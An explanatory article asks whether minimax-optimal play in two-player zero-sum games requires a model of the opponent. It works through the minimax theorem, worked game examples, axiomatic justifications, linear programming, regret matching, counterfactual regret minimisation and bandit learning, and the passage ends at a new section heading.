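# Does minimax-optimal play in zero-sum games require a model of the opponent?

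## Zero-sum games and what it means to model an opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff against any opponent. It therefore seems that a player could be competent without a model of the opponent, but this depends on what counts as a model. Researchers use the term "opponent model" for at least five different things.

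### Strategies, values and guarantees

Matching pennies introduces most of the vocabulary. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and both then uncover their coins. Even takes both pennies if they match, and Odd takes both if they differ. From Even's side the payoffs are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even shows tails | −1 | +1 |

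Odd's payoffs are these numbers with the signs reversed, so a single table describes the game. Any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has such a *payoff matrix* A. Its entry in row i and column j is what the column player pays the row player when the row player chooses action i and the column player chooses action j.

If Even always shows heads, an opponent who notices will win a penny every round. Even can avoid this with a *mixed strategy*, which gives each action a probability. If x gives the row player's probabilities and y the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of the payoffs for every pair of actions, each multiplied by the probability that the players choose that pair. In games with many moves, a *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. Researchers in reinforcement learning,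 where programs learn from rewards, call this a *policy*.

Suppose Even shows heads with probability p. If Odd shows heads, Even expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies per round, and if Odd shows tails, Even expects 1 − 2p. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, when both are zero. Even can therefore guarantee an average of zero by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side, and no other strategy guarantees as much. By the same arithmetic, Odd can hold Even to an average of zero.

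It is no accident of this game that the two guarantees meet. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem, according to which they meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

v = max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

The first expression is the most the row player can secure when it must commit to a mixed strategy before the column player responds. The second is the most it can secure when the column player must commit first. Roth (2026) explains in *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* that going first can never help in such a game, and by the minimax theorem it does not hurt either. Even, for example, can announce in advance that it will choose by coin toss without reducing the expected payoff it can secure.

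The number v is the *value of the game*, and a *minimax strategy* is one that guarantees at least v against every opponent. For the column player, the guarantee is a loss of at most v. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* calls this a "safety strategy", and poker writers call it "game-theoretic optimal" or GTO play.

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against one particular opponent strategy. If Odd shows heads six times in ten, Even's best response is to show heads every time, which earns an average of 0.2 pennies a round. Tossing the coin against the same Odd still earns an average of zero. When two strategies are best responses to each other, they form a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium and minimax strategies are the same, and every equilibrium has the same payoff, v. With more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, this no longer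 holds. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) points out that an equilibrium strategy in these games may guarantee nothing if the other players deviate from the equilibrium.

A strategy's *exploitability* is the guarantee, v, minus what the strategy earns against its worst-case opponent. In matching pennies, an Even who shows heads six times in ten has an exploitability of 0.2. An Even who always shows heads has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in the game, even though this was the best response to a careless Odd.

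Poker adds *hidden information*. A player sees its own cards but not the opponent's, so it cannot tell some situations apart. Game theorists group such situations into an *information set*, and a strategy must treat all of them alike. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) explains that the minimax theorem still holds if the players have *perfect recall*, meaning they never forget what they have seen and done.

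### Five senses of "opponent model"

Ganzfried and Sun describe a small poker game. One player, the bettor, receives a king or a jack with equal probability. The other, the caller, always has a queen. Each player puts $1 in the pot. The bettor then bets either $10 or $1, and the caller calls or folds. If the caller folds, the bettor takes the pot for a profit of $1. If the caller calls, the higher card wins the pot and the bet. The caller might have at least five different things that somebody would describe as a model of the bettor.

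The simplest model is a *game description*, which gives the opponent's legal actions and the payoffs. Here it consists of the two cards the bettor may hold, the two bet sizes and the rule for who wins. It doesn't describe how any bettor uses those options.

A *simulated opponent* is an ideal or worst-case player used to compute a strategy. To prepare the caller, a program might test each calling rule against the bettor who would exploit it most, or it might play both seats and keep adjusting both strategies. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) took the second approach in Leduc Hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards and 936 information sets. It used an algorithm that repeatedly improves both players' strategies, and after a million iterations the resulting strategy's exploitability was below one millionth. The output was a table of action probabilities for every information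 set. The opponent in this computation did not represent any particular player, and no record of anyone's play was used.

A *hidden-information belief* is a probability distribution over what the opponent privately holds or knows. For a caller facing a $10 bet, the relevant belief is the probability that the bettor holds a king. A call wins or loses $11, counting the caller's own dollar in the pot, and a fold loses $1, so calling is better whenever that probability is below 6/11. If the bettor bets $10 with every king and half of the jacks, two in three bets come from a king, and the caller should fold. If the bettor bets $10 with every card, only half of the bets come from a king, and the caller should call. The rules and the visible bet are the same in both cases, so the belief also depends on an assumption about how often the bettor bets with each card. That assumption might come from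 watching this bettor or from a strategy computed beforehand for an ideal one.

A *policy model* represents how the actual opponent behaves and can be used to predict its actions. The caller's policy model would be an estimate of how often this bettor bets $10 with a king and how often with a jack. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses "opponent modeling" in this sense, to mean predicting how others will act from repeated play so that a learner can best-respond. Hidden cards make the estimate hard to form, because a caller who folds never sees the bettor's card and so cannot tell whether to count the bet under kings or jacks. The network built by Caen and colleagues takes as input the running rates at which its opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation, and one of its two outputs predicts the opponent's next action.

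A *mental-state model* represents the actual opponent's goals, beliefs or skill. Examples are "this bettor thinks I scare easily" and "this bettor is a beginner". A tally of past bets can predict the next bet without attributing any of these to the opponent, so it is not a mental-state model. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents played long sessions of Texas Hold'em poker. Agents with persistent memory formed increasingly elaborate models of their opponents, up to reasoning about what an opponent expected of them, while agents without memory formed none in any run. The experiment shows when such models appear, but it doesn't show whether sound poker needs them.

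Much of the disagreement over whether a given program models its opponent comes from switching between these senses. Minimax search, the classic look-ahead procedure in chess programs, assumes that the opponent will always make the move that is worst for the program. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes opponent modelling in chess as an attempt to do better than minimax search by exploiting the limitations of real players. A later chapter of the survey reports that minimax search is itself a special case of recursive opponent modelling, in which the program assumes the opponent's evaluation of each position is the exact negative of its own. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that minimax search assumes an opponent with the same knowledge as the player, and reserves the term "opponent modeling" for methods that drop this assumption.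 *Minibal* (2026), a paper on programs that aim for an even game instead of a win, is subtitled "Balanced Game-Playing Without Opponent Modeling", yet its search assumes that the opponent picks the move that maximizes its own score.

None of these papers is mistaken, because each uses "opponent model" to mean either a simulated opponent, which minimax search has, or a policy model, which it does not have.

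A quick way to tell the senses apart is to imagine that a new player replaces the bettor. The game description is still correct, and so is any strategy the caller computed with a simulated opponent, but a policy model or mental-state model of the first bettor is now out of date. The caller's belief about the hidden card changes if it was based on the first bettor's habits, but not if it was based on an ideal bettor's strategy. The senses also differ in when the caller needs them. The caller can discard a simulated opponent before the first hand and keep only a table of probabilities, whereas a policy model is useful only during play, while it can still affect a decision.

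Whether good play requires an opponent model therefore depends on what "model" means. Even if a minimax player can ignore its opponent's habits, it may still need the rules of the game, or a worst-case opponent to practise against. An algorithm that plays millions of hands against itself may or may not produce a player that represents the opponents it meets. The answer can also depend on whether the goal is to guarantee v or to take as much as possible from an opponent who makes mistakes.

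### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that minimax play needs no opponent model may mean that the strategy does not depend on who the opponent is, that a player can find it without information about the opponent, or that the player has no representation of an opponent. The first claim is about the strategy, the second about how it is found, and the third about the inner workings of whatever plays it. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

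A minimax strategy does not depend on the opponent, but neither does any other fixed rule, including very bad ones. In matching pennies, a player can toss a fair coin whether the opponent is a friend, a stranger or a machine, and can just as well show heads every time. The minimax strategy differs from other fixed rules because it also comes with a guarantee.

Roth remarks that players can compute minimax strategies "without needing to reason about what the other player is doing", and concludes that zero-sum games call for no counter-speculation. He is right about what the other player is actually doing, but the computation does involve what the other player *could* do. In Pick a Hand, a game from *Game Theory, Alive*, one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other chooses a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The chooser's minimax strategy is to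 pick the left hand two times in three, which guarantees an average of 2/3 of a coin. Calculating that figure requires knowing how many coins each hand may hold and taking a minimum over all the ways of hiding them, but it requires nothing about the hider's personality. The claim that the strategy can be found "without information about the opponent" is therefore true if "information" means a policy model, and false of this calculation if it includes the game description.

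The claim that the player holds no representation of the opponent is about what the player contains, and neither of the other two claims settles it. In the first phase of training the StratFormer network, Caen and colleagues had the agent play from the precomputed equilibrium table, except for a random action 15 percent of the time, while the network learned to predict each opponent's next action. The agent's play took no account of the opponent, but the network was still acquiring a model of each opponent's policy. A program can also adapt to its opponents without making predictions about them. It may have several ready-made strategies, each suited to a different kind of opponent, and learn which does best. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling, since the strategies encode the behaviour of the opponents they suit.

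Observing an agent's play does not establish whether it models its opponent, because two agents can choose the same action for unrelated reasons. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models at poker, acknowledges this. Its score for reading opponents therefore combines how much an agent's play varies between opponents with how specifically its written reasoning describes their tendencies. The written reasoning helps, but it is also the agent's output and may not match the process that selected the action.

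This question bears on the more general thesis that every successful agent must contain a model of what it deals with. Supporters of the thesis cite the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics, and more recent selection theorems, which infer an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. A minimax player seems to be a counterexample because it can succeed against opponents it has never observed. Whether it is one depends on which kind of model the theorems require and on the player's internal structure.

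## Why a minimax strategy works against any opponent

A minimax player can do well against opponents it has never observed because the definition of the strategy takes every possible opponent into account. The proof is short, but it is harder to say whether a player who knows something about the opponent has a good reason to use the strategy.

### The guarantee

Each of the row player's mixed strategies x has a worst case, the smallest value that xᵀAy takes over all the column player's strategies y. Let x* be a strategy with the best worst case. By definition, v is what x* earns in that worst case, so for any y at all,

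x*ᵀAy ≥ min over y′ of x*ᵀAy′ = v

The inequality holds because no number in a set is smaller than the set's minimum. It therefore covers every opponent strategy y, whether the opponent is trying to win, trying to lose or playing at random. The guarantee still holds if the opponent knows x* and changes y from round to round in response to earlier play, but not if the opponent knows the outcome of the player's random draw before choosing a move. Because v is an average, the player can still lose any particular round.

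A strategy that earns at least v against each of the opponent's actions also earns at least v against any mixture of them, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against the individual actions. It is therefore enough to check a strategy against the individual actions. The game description lists these actions, and the derivation uses nothing else about the opponent, not even the opponent's payoffs. Those payoffs matter only for showing that the player cannot expect more than v against a competent opponent, who by the minimax theorem has a strategy that concedes no more than v.

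In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, a player does not need to guess which one the opponent has in mind, because every equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. Suppose x and y form an equilibrium in which the row player earns a. Since y is a best response and the game is zero-sum, y makes the row player's payoff as small as possible, so a is the least that x can earn. If another strategy guaranteed more than a, it would earn more than a against y, and x would not be a best response to y. So x is a minimax strategy, and by the same reasoning so is y. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a similar proof.

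*Game Theory, Alive* proves the converse, that any pair of minimax strategies, one for each player, forms an equilibrium. If x and y are such a pair, x earns at least v, the value of the game, and y concedes at most v. The payoff is therefore exactly v, and neither player can gain by switching alone. If the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, the two strategies still form an equilibrium with the same payoff. Game theorists call such equilibria *interchangeable*.

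In the textbook's game Submarine Salvo, for example, a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who cannot see it drops one bomb, winning $1 for a hit. The submarine can choose with equal probability among the eight positions that avoid the centre, or among four of those positions that do not overlap one another. Both are minimax strategies because no square has more than a 1/4 chance of being occupied. The bomber's minimax strategy is to choose with equal probability among the four squares in the middle of the sides. Every submarine position covers exactly one of these squares, so the bomber hits a quarter of the time whichever strategy the submarine uses.

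### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss counts double when either player shows scissors. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent shows rock | Opponent shows paper | Opponent shows scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
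| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The minimax strategy is to show rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Its average payoffs are:

- against rock, 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- against paper, 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
- against scissors, 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Both players face the same payoffs, so the game's value is 0, and only one strategy guarantees it. If r, p and s are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, then averaging at least 0 requires p ≥ 2s against rock, 2s ≥ r against paper, and r ≥ p against scissors. All three can hold only if r = p = 2s, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Randomising is not enough by itself, since a player who kept the equal probabilities of the ordinary game would lose an average of 1/3 of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

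The minimax strategy can earn less than the best response to a particular opponent. The best response to an opponent who always shows rock is paper, which earns 1 point a round, and the best response to one who always shows scissors is rock, which earns 2. The minimax strategy earns 0 against both, and against every other opponent. (In poker, a minimax strategy does profit from some mistakes.) But paper is the worst reply to constant scissors and loses 2 points a round, so a player who wants more than 0 needs some information about its opponent.

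### Why settle for the guarantee?

A player may have information about how the opponent plays, perhaps after watching them show rock forty times in a row. The proof establishes the payoff the minimax strategy guarantees, but doesn't show that this player should use it.

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recommended minimax play in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) quotes a later summary by the game theorist Michael Bacharach, who found two arguments for it in the book. The first appeals to caution, because the player has no valid basis for assigning probabilities to what the opponent will do. The second asks the player to imagine moving first, against an opponent who sees the chosen strategy before replying. Every strategy then earns its worst-case payoff, so the minimax strategy is best. Daniel Ellsberg criticized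 this second argument in 1956, and Bacharach agreed that it lacked convincing reasons to assume such an opponent.

The assumption is more plausible in some settings than in others. Brown and colleagues mention the argument that an adversary would eventually work out an agent's policy over repeated play. This fits a long match against an observant professional, but not a single round against a stranger or a game against someone who has played rock forty times and seems likely to play it again. The appeal to caution has a similar weakness, since forty rocks give the player a basis for assigning probabilities.

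In a more careful argument, player A is certain that player B correctly predicts the payoff from B's own choice and never passes up an option B believes is better. B always has a strategy that limits A to v. If B were about to concede more, B would know it and switch, so A cannot expect more than v from any strategy. The minimax strategy yields at least v, so A loses nothing by playing it. The reasoning is valid, but its premise is a model of B's mental state, though a very simple one, because it describes B's beliefs and rationality.

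It also does not follow that A must play the minimax strategy. If A were sure that B would play (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in the double-stakes game, A could show rock every time and still average 0. Under any fixed belief about the opponent, a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so randomising can match the best single action but not beat it.

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) objected to minimax play from the subjective, or Bayesian, view of probability. On this view, a player can assign probabilities to an opponent's choice, as to any other uncertain event, and should take the action with the highest expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who gives rock a 90 percent chance and scissors 10 percent expects 0.8 points from paper and 0 from the minimax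 strategy. A player who suspects a trap can raise the probability of scissors and recalculate. Kadane and Larkey concluded that the distinction between zero-sum and other games, which is important in conventional theory, appears unimportant when players reason this way.

The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that their approach throws away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Even when players expect less than complete rationality, he argued, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations. This is a good reply when the information is true. But by advising players on what to believe about the opponent, Harsanyi concedes that the right choice depends on those beliefs, and he gives no reason to ignore the fact that an opponent has played rock forty times.

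The usual axioms of expected utility do not commit a player to minimax play whatever it believes. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo² Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, point out that these axioms do not imply that a player should value a zero-sum game at v. To obtain that valuation, they add an axiom about averaging. It says that replacing two of the opponent's actions with copies of their average never makes the game worse for the player, because the opponent has less control, and that doing the same to two of the player's own actions never makes it better. Someone who satisfies this axiom behaves as if facing an opponent, and the three economists acknowledge that their result implicitly assumes a belief in such an opponent. They also acknowledge that valuing a game at v does not by itself justify playing a minimax strategy.

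Brandl and Brandt's 2019 paper does derive the strategy. It starts from three axioms about how someone should play across different games:

- *Consequentialism*: only payoffs matter, not the names of actions. If the rules add a second action identical to rock, the total probability of the two rocks should equal the old probability of rock.
- *Consistency*: suppose the same pair of strategies, one for each player, is right in two different games. If a coin toss decides which game the players are in, and they must choose before seeing the result, that pair is still right.
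- *Rationality*: a player does not choose an action that earns less than some other action against everything the opponent can do.

*Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) describes consistency as an application of the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that if someone would make the same choice whether or not an event occurs, they should make it before finding out.

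The proof supposes that one player's strategy is not a best response to the other's. It then duplicates actions, relabels them and uses coin tosses to average the resulting games. Consequentialism and consistency ensure that the original choice is preserved at each step. This leaves only two actions, and the player is choosing the one that is worse against every opposing action, which rationality forbids. The axioms look mild, and each would appeal to many people who see no merit in worst-case reasoning.

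The opponent enters through consistency, which applies only when *both* players' strategies carry over from one game to the other. Brandl and Brandt show why with two small games:

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In each game, the row player's only minimax strategy is to choose top one time in three. But if a fair coin decides which game is played, top earns an average of 2 whatever the opponent does and bottom earns 1, so the row player should always choose top. The consistency axiom does not apply here because the column player's minimax strategy changes, from left two times in three in game 1 to left one time in three in game 2. A version of the axiom that ignored the opponent's strategy would contradict minimax play. The theorem therefore covers a player who satisfies the axioms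 and "ascribes the same properties to his opponent", which nobody has reason to do when watching a machine that only shows rock.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, assume less. They consider rules that classify actions as plausible or implausible in a game and in every smaller game made by removing actions. A player's plausible actions must all be best responses to one shared belief about the opponent, and they must stay plausible when implausible actions are removed. In almost all zero-sum games, only one rule meets both conditions, and it selects exactly the actions that have positive probability in equilibrium. Neither player needs to know that the other is rational, though both must understand that plausible actions stay plausible. The conclusion is also weaker, because it doesn't determine the probabilities. In double-stakes rock-paper-scissors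 all three actions are plausible, so the theorem is no reason to prefer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to always playing paper.

It is therefore harder to defend minimax play as the *uniquely rational* choice than to defend its guarantee. Choosing a strategy by its worst case requires no assumption about the opponent, but choosing one by its expected payoff does. Such assumptions help justify the strategy, but a player can follow it without them. For example, a program can draw its moves from the distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) without any information about whether its opponent is rational, informed or cautious.

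### More players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero

The guarantee and the equilibrium coincide only in two-player zero-sum games. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper includes a simple game in which they differ. Two players each choose action 1 or action 2. If both choose 1, each gets 2 points. If both choose 2, each gets 1 point. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

Both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing 2. The equilibria are not interchangeable, because if one player follows the first and the other follows the second, both get 0. Neither action therefore guarantees more than 0. The earlier proof fails here because a player's best response raises the other player's payoff instead of lowering it.

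Each player can still look for the strategy with the best worst case. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that this strategy depends only on the player's own payoffs. In this game, it is to choose action 1 one time in three, which earns an average of 2/3 whatever the other player does. If both players do this, they are in a third equilibrium, but each earns only a third of what they could get by both choosing 1. To do better, a player has to predict the other's choice from a convention, a conversation or past behaviour. A policy model can therefore be valuable even when neither player makes mistakes. In some other games, the strategy with the best worst case is not part of any equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt credit an example to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972).

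With three players, worst-case reasoning can fail to guide play even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In a game from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, Ann, Bob and Cy each point at one of the others. If two of them point at each other, each of those two gets 1 point and the third loses 2. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If Ann and Bob point at each other, they are in equilibrium whatever Cy does, since neither can get more than 1 and Cy cannot break up the pair. But pointing at Bob earns Ann 1 point only if Bob points back. If Bob and Cy point at each other, Ann loses 2, the worst result in the game, whatever she does. All her strategies therefore have the same worst case, so worst-case reasoning cannot help her choose between them, and her best choice depends on whom Bob and Cy point at.

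Beliefs also become more complicated with more than two players. In a two-player game, as Brandl and Brandt explain, a belief about the opponent has the same form as a mixed strategy, so two beliefs that justify each other already look like an equilibrium. With three players, Ann's belief covers combinations of Bob's and Cy's actions. She may think their choices are linked, and she and Bob may disagree about Cy. Turning such beliefs into an equilibrium requires further assumptions, and even then Ann's strategy has no guaranteed payoff like v. Programs such as Pluribus have nevertheless beaten elite players at multiplayer poker without such a guarantee.

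## How minimax strategies are computed and learned

A minimax strategy works against any opponent, and a computer can calculate it from the rules of the game before playing anyone. If the rules are not available, a player has to learn by playing, and its payoffs then depend on how its opponent behaves.

### Linear programming

Roth uses a small election game as an example. One candidate campaigns on the economy or on society, and the other campaigns on morality or on tax cuts. The first candidate's payoffs are:

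| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | −1 |
| Society | −2 | 1 |

If the first candidate picks the economy with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 against morality and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against tax cuts. The best guarantee is the largest number g for which some p satisfies both 5p − 2 ≥ g and 1 − 2p ≥ g. The two expressions are equal at p = 3/7, where both equal 1/7. The minimax strategy is therefore to pick the economy with probability 3/7, and the value of the game is 1/7.

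The same method works for any payoff matrix A. If the player has m actions and xᵢ is the probability of action i, the problem is:

- maximise g
- subject to x₁A₁ⱼ + … + xₘAₘⱼ ≥ g for every opposing action j
- with x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and no xᵢ below zero

Finding a minimax strategy is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. The only input is the game description. The program has one constraint for each action the opponent could take, and no constraint depends on how often a real opponent takes that action.

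The calculation also yields a simulated opponent. Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*, and here the dual is the other player's search for a minimax strategy. In Roth's game, the second candidate should pick morality two times in seven and tax cuts five times in seven. Weighting the first candidate's two payoffs by these probabilities gives

2/7 × (5p − 2) + 5/7 × (1 − 2p) = 1/7

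for every p. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than 1/7. The simulated opponent proves that the guarantee is the best possible, but it is no evidence of how any real candidate campaigns.

In games with many moves, the matrix is enormous because each row represents a complete plan for every situation. A player with 30 information sets and two actions in each has more than a billion plans. A more compact linear program avoids this growth by using one variable for each sequence of the player's own moves. For very large games, though, researchers usually use methods that improve a strategy step by step.

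### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, is one of the simplest of these methods. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action against the opponent's same moves. In each round, the player chooses each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses uniformly at random.

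In self-play, a program runs this procedure for both seats. The first four rounds of double-stakes rock-paper-scissors go as follows, with both copies using the same strategy because the game is symmetric:

| Round | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regret after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |
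| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −4/3, 1, 2/3 |

In round 2, for example, both copies show rock and earn 0. Paper would have earned 1 and scissors −2, so the regret for paper rises by 1 and the regret for scissors falls by 2. The copies then drift from rock to paper, and then towards scissors. The strategy in any single round is unreliable, but the average over all rounds approaches the minimax strategy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

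Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove a general version of the classic result behind this. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies and u the row player's average payoff. The row player's regret per round, measured against the best fixed action, is max over x of xᵀAȳ, minus u. The column player's is u minus the minimum over y of x̄ᵀAy. When the two are added, u cancels:

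(max over x of xᵀAȳ) − (min over y of x̄ᵀAy) = the two players' combined regret per round

The left side is the exploitability of x̄ plus the exploitability of ȳ. So if both players' regret per round falls to zero, as it does under regret matching, their average strategies approach minimax strategies. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum.

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), introduced by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, extends regret matching to games such as poker. The program runs a separate regret matcher at every information set. It compares the actions there by their counterfactual values, which are expected payoffs calculated as if the player had always chosen the actions that lead to that point. The cards and the opponent's strategy still determine how much weight each hidden possibility receives.

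In Ganzfried and Sun's king-and-jack game, suppose the simulated bettor currently bets $10 with every king and half of its jacks, and $1 with the other jacks. The caller faces a $10 bet from a king with probability 1/2 and from a jack with probability 1/4. The counterfactual value of calling that bet is 1/2 × (−11) + 1/4 × 11 = −2.75, and that of folding is 3/4 × (−1) = −0.75, so the caller's regret for folding rises relative to its regret for calling. The program updates the bettor in the same way against the caller's current strategy, and repeats.

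Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the player's positive regrets at each information set. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, as they do in matrix games. In this game, the bettor ends up betting $10 with every king and with five out of six jacks. The caller calls a $10 bet one time in four and always calls a $1 bet, and the bettor wins an average of 75 cents a hand.

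During the computation, the program has an exact description of the simulated bettor's strategy because it generated that strategy itself. This description would be a policy model if the caller were going to play against that bettor, but otherwise it only serves to compute the caller's strategy. Some poker programs repeat part of the computation during play, and large self-play systems replace the table of probabilities with a neural network, but neither change by itself adds data about the actual opponent.

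### Learning from payoffs alone

Regret matching in self-play needs the payoffs of actions that the player did not take. A player who doesn't know the rules may see only the payoff of the action it chose, not what the opponent did or what another action would have earned. This is called *bandit feedback*.

The classic algorithm for this setting is Exp3, which Peter Auer and three colleagues published in 2002. It requires only a list of the player's own actions and the range of possible payoffs. A common version converts payoffs to losses, from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst, and works as follows:

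1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe the loss ℓ and divide it by p, the probability that the chosen action had.
4. Multiply the chosen action's weight by e^(−ηℓ/p), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. Leave the other weights alone.
5. Return to step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for how rarely the player tries some actions. Suppose an action has probability 1/4 and a loss of 0.6. The estimate is 0.6 ÷ 1/4 = 2.4 one time in four and 0 the rest of the time, so on average it equals the true loss. The division also makes the estimate noisier, and the noise grows as the probability gets smaller.

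Over T rounds with m actions and learning rate η, the expected regret against the best fixed action is at most (ln m)/η + ηmT/2. The first term is large when η is low, because the player is slow to abandon bad actions, and the second is large when η is high, because the player reacts to noise. Choosing η to minimise the sum gives a bound of √(2mT ln m), which grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round falls towards zero.

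Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, give a short proof that low regret secures the value of the game. Let b₁, …, b_T be the opponent's actions, chosen in any way at all, and let x* be a minimax strategy. Then

total payoff of the best fixed action ≥ x*ᵀAb₁ + … + x*ᵀAb_T ≥ Tv

The first inequality holds because x* is a mixture of fixed actions. Its total is a weighted average of their totals and cannot exceed the largest of them. The second holds because x* earns at least v against every opposing action. The player's own expected total is the total of the best fixed action minus the regret, so dividing by T gives

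average payoff ≥ v − regret/T

The minimax strategy appears only in the proof. The player never calculates x*, v or A, and may not know how many actions the opponent has.

The guarantee is also usable in practice. Ito and colleagues give a regret bound of 8√(mT) + 2 for Tsallis-INF, a more recent relative of Exp3, when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this means a player who starts without knowing the rules falls short of v by at most 0.014 points a round, on average, over a million rounds. The player may do much worse in the first thousand rounds, and an opponent who could see its current probabilities could often beat it in the next round.

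A player can even learn to approximate equilibrium play without knowing it has an opponent. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a learning rule "radically uncoupled" if the player's strategy does not depend on the opponent's actions or payoffs. They constructed simple rules of this kind whose play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-person game, including games that are not zero-sum.

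### Whether the learner's weights are a policy model

An Exp3 player can earn more than v against a weak opponent. Suppose it plays double-stakes rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. On the scale from 0 to 1, the losses are 0.5 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 1 for scissors. Each round lowers the logarithm of an action's weight by η times the action's loss, on average. With η = 0.1, 100 rounds lower it by about 2.5 for paper, 5 for rock and 10 for scissors. If the noise averages out, paper's weight is then 12 times rock's, and the player plays paper 92 percent of the time. It earns about 0.9 points a round, compared with 0 for the minimax strategy.

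The opponent doesn't have to be completely predictable. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors who plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. Always playing paper would win the first half and draw the second, averaging half a point a round. A player with low regret must come close to this average, while the minimax strategy again averages 0.

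The weights are arguably a model of the opponent. They go out of date when the opponent changes, just as a policy model would. Someone who had the payoff table could also use them to infer how the opponent has played. In the double-stakes game, the average losses of the three actions determine how often the opponent has shown rock, paper and scissors. The survey *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* describes the family of algorithms that includes Exp3 as "best-responding to the past history of play", with a penalty that discourages the player from committing too early. On that description, the player seems to keep a record of the opponent's past play and respond to it.

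But the Exp3 player cannot work backwards from its weights to the opponent's actions, because it has neither the payoff table nor a list of those actions. Its weights would be the same if it were choosing among three slot machines that paid the same amounts as the game. The weights record how well the player's own actions have done, and the player cannot use them to predict what the opponent will do next. A policy model is defined as something able to predict the opponent's actions, so the weights are not one, although a better-informed observer could use them to build one.

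A player with a policy model of its opponent can behave identically to a player without one. Suppose two programs have the payoff table A and see every action the opponent takes. One counts how often the opponent has taken each action and multiplies the counts by A to score its own actions. The other keeps a running total of what each of its own actions would have earned. Since A(b₁ + … + b_T) = Ab₁ + … + Ab_T, where each b is now a vector with a 1 in the place of the opponent's action and 0 elsewhere, the two programs compute the same scores and make the same choices. Yet only the first contains a policy model, a crude one made of action frequencies. Exploiting a weak opponent is therefore poor evidence that a player has a policy model.

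### Games with many steps

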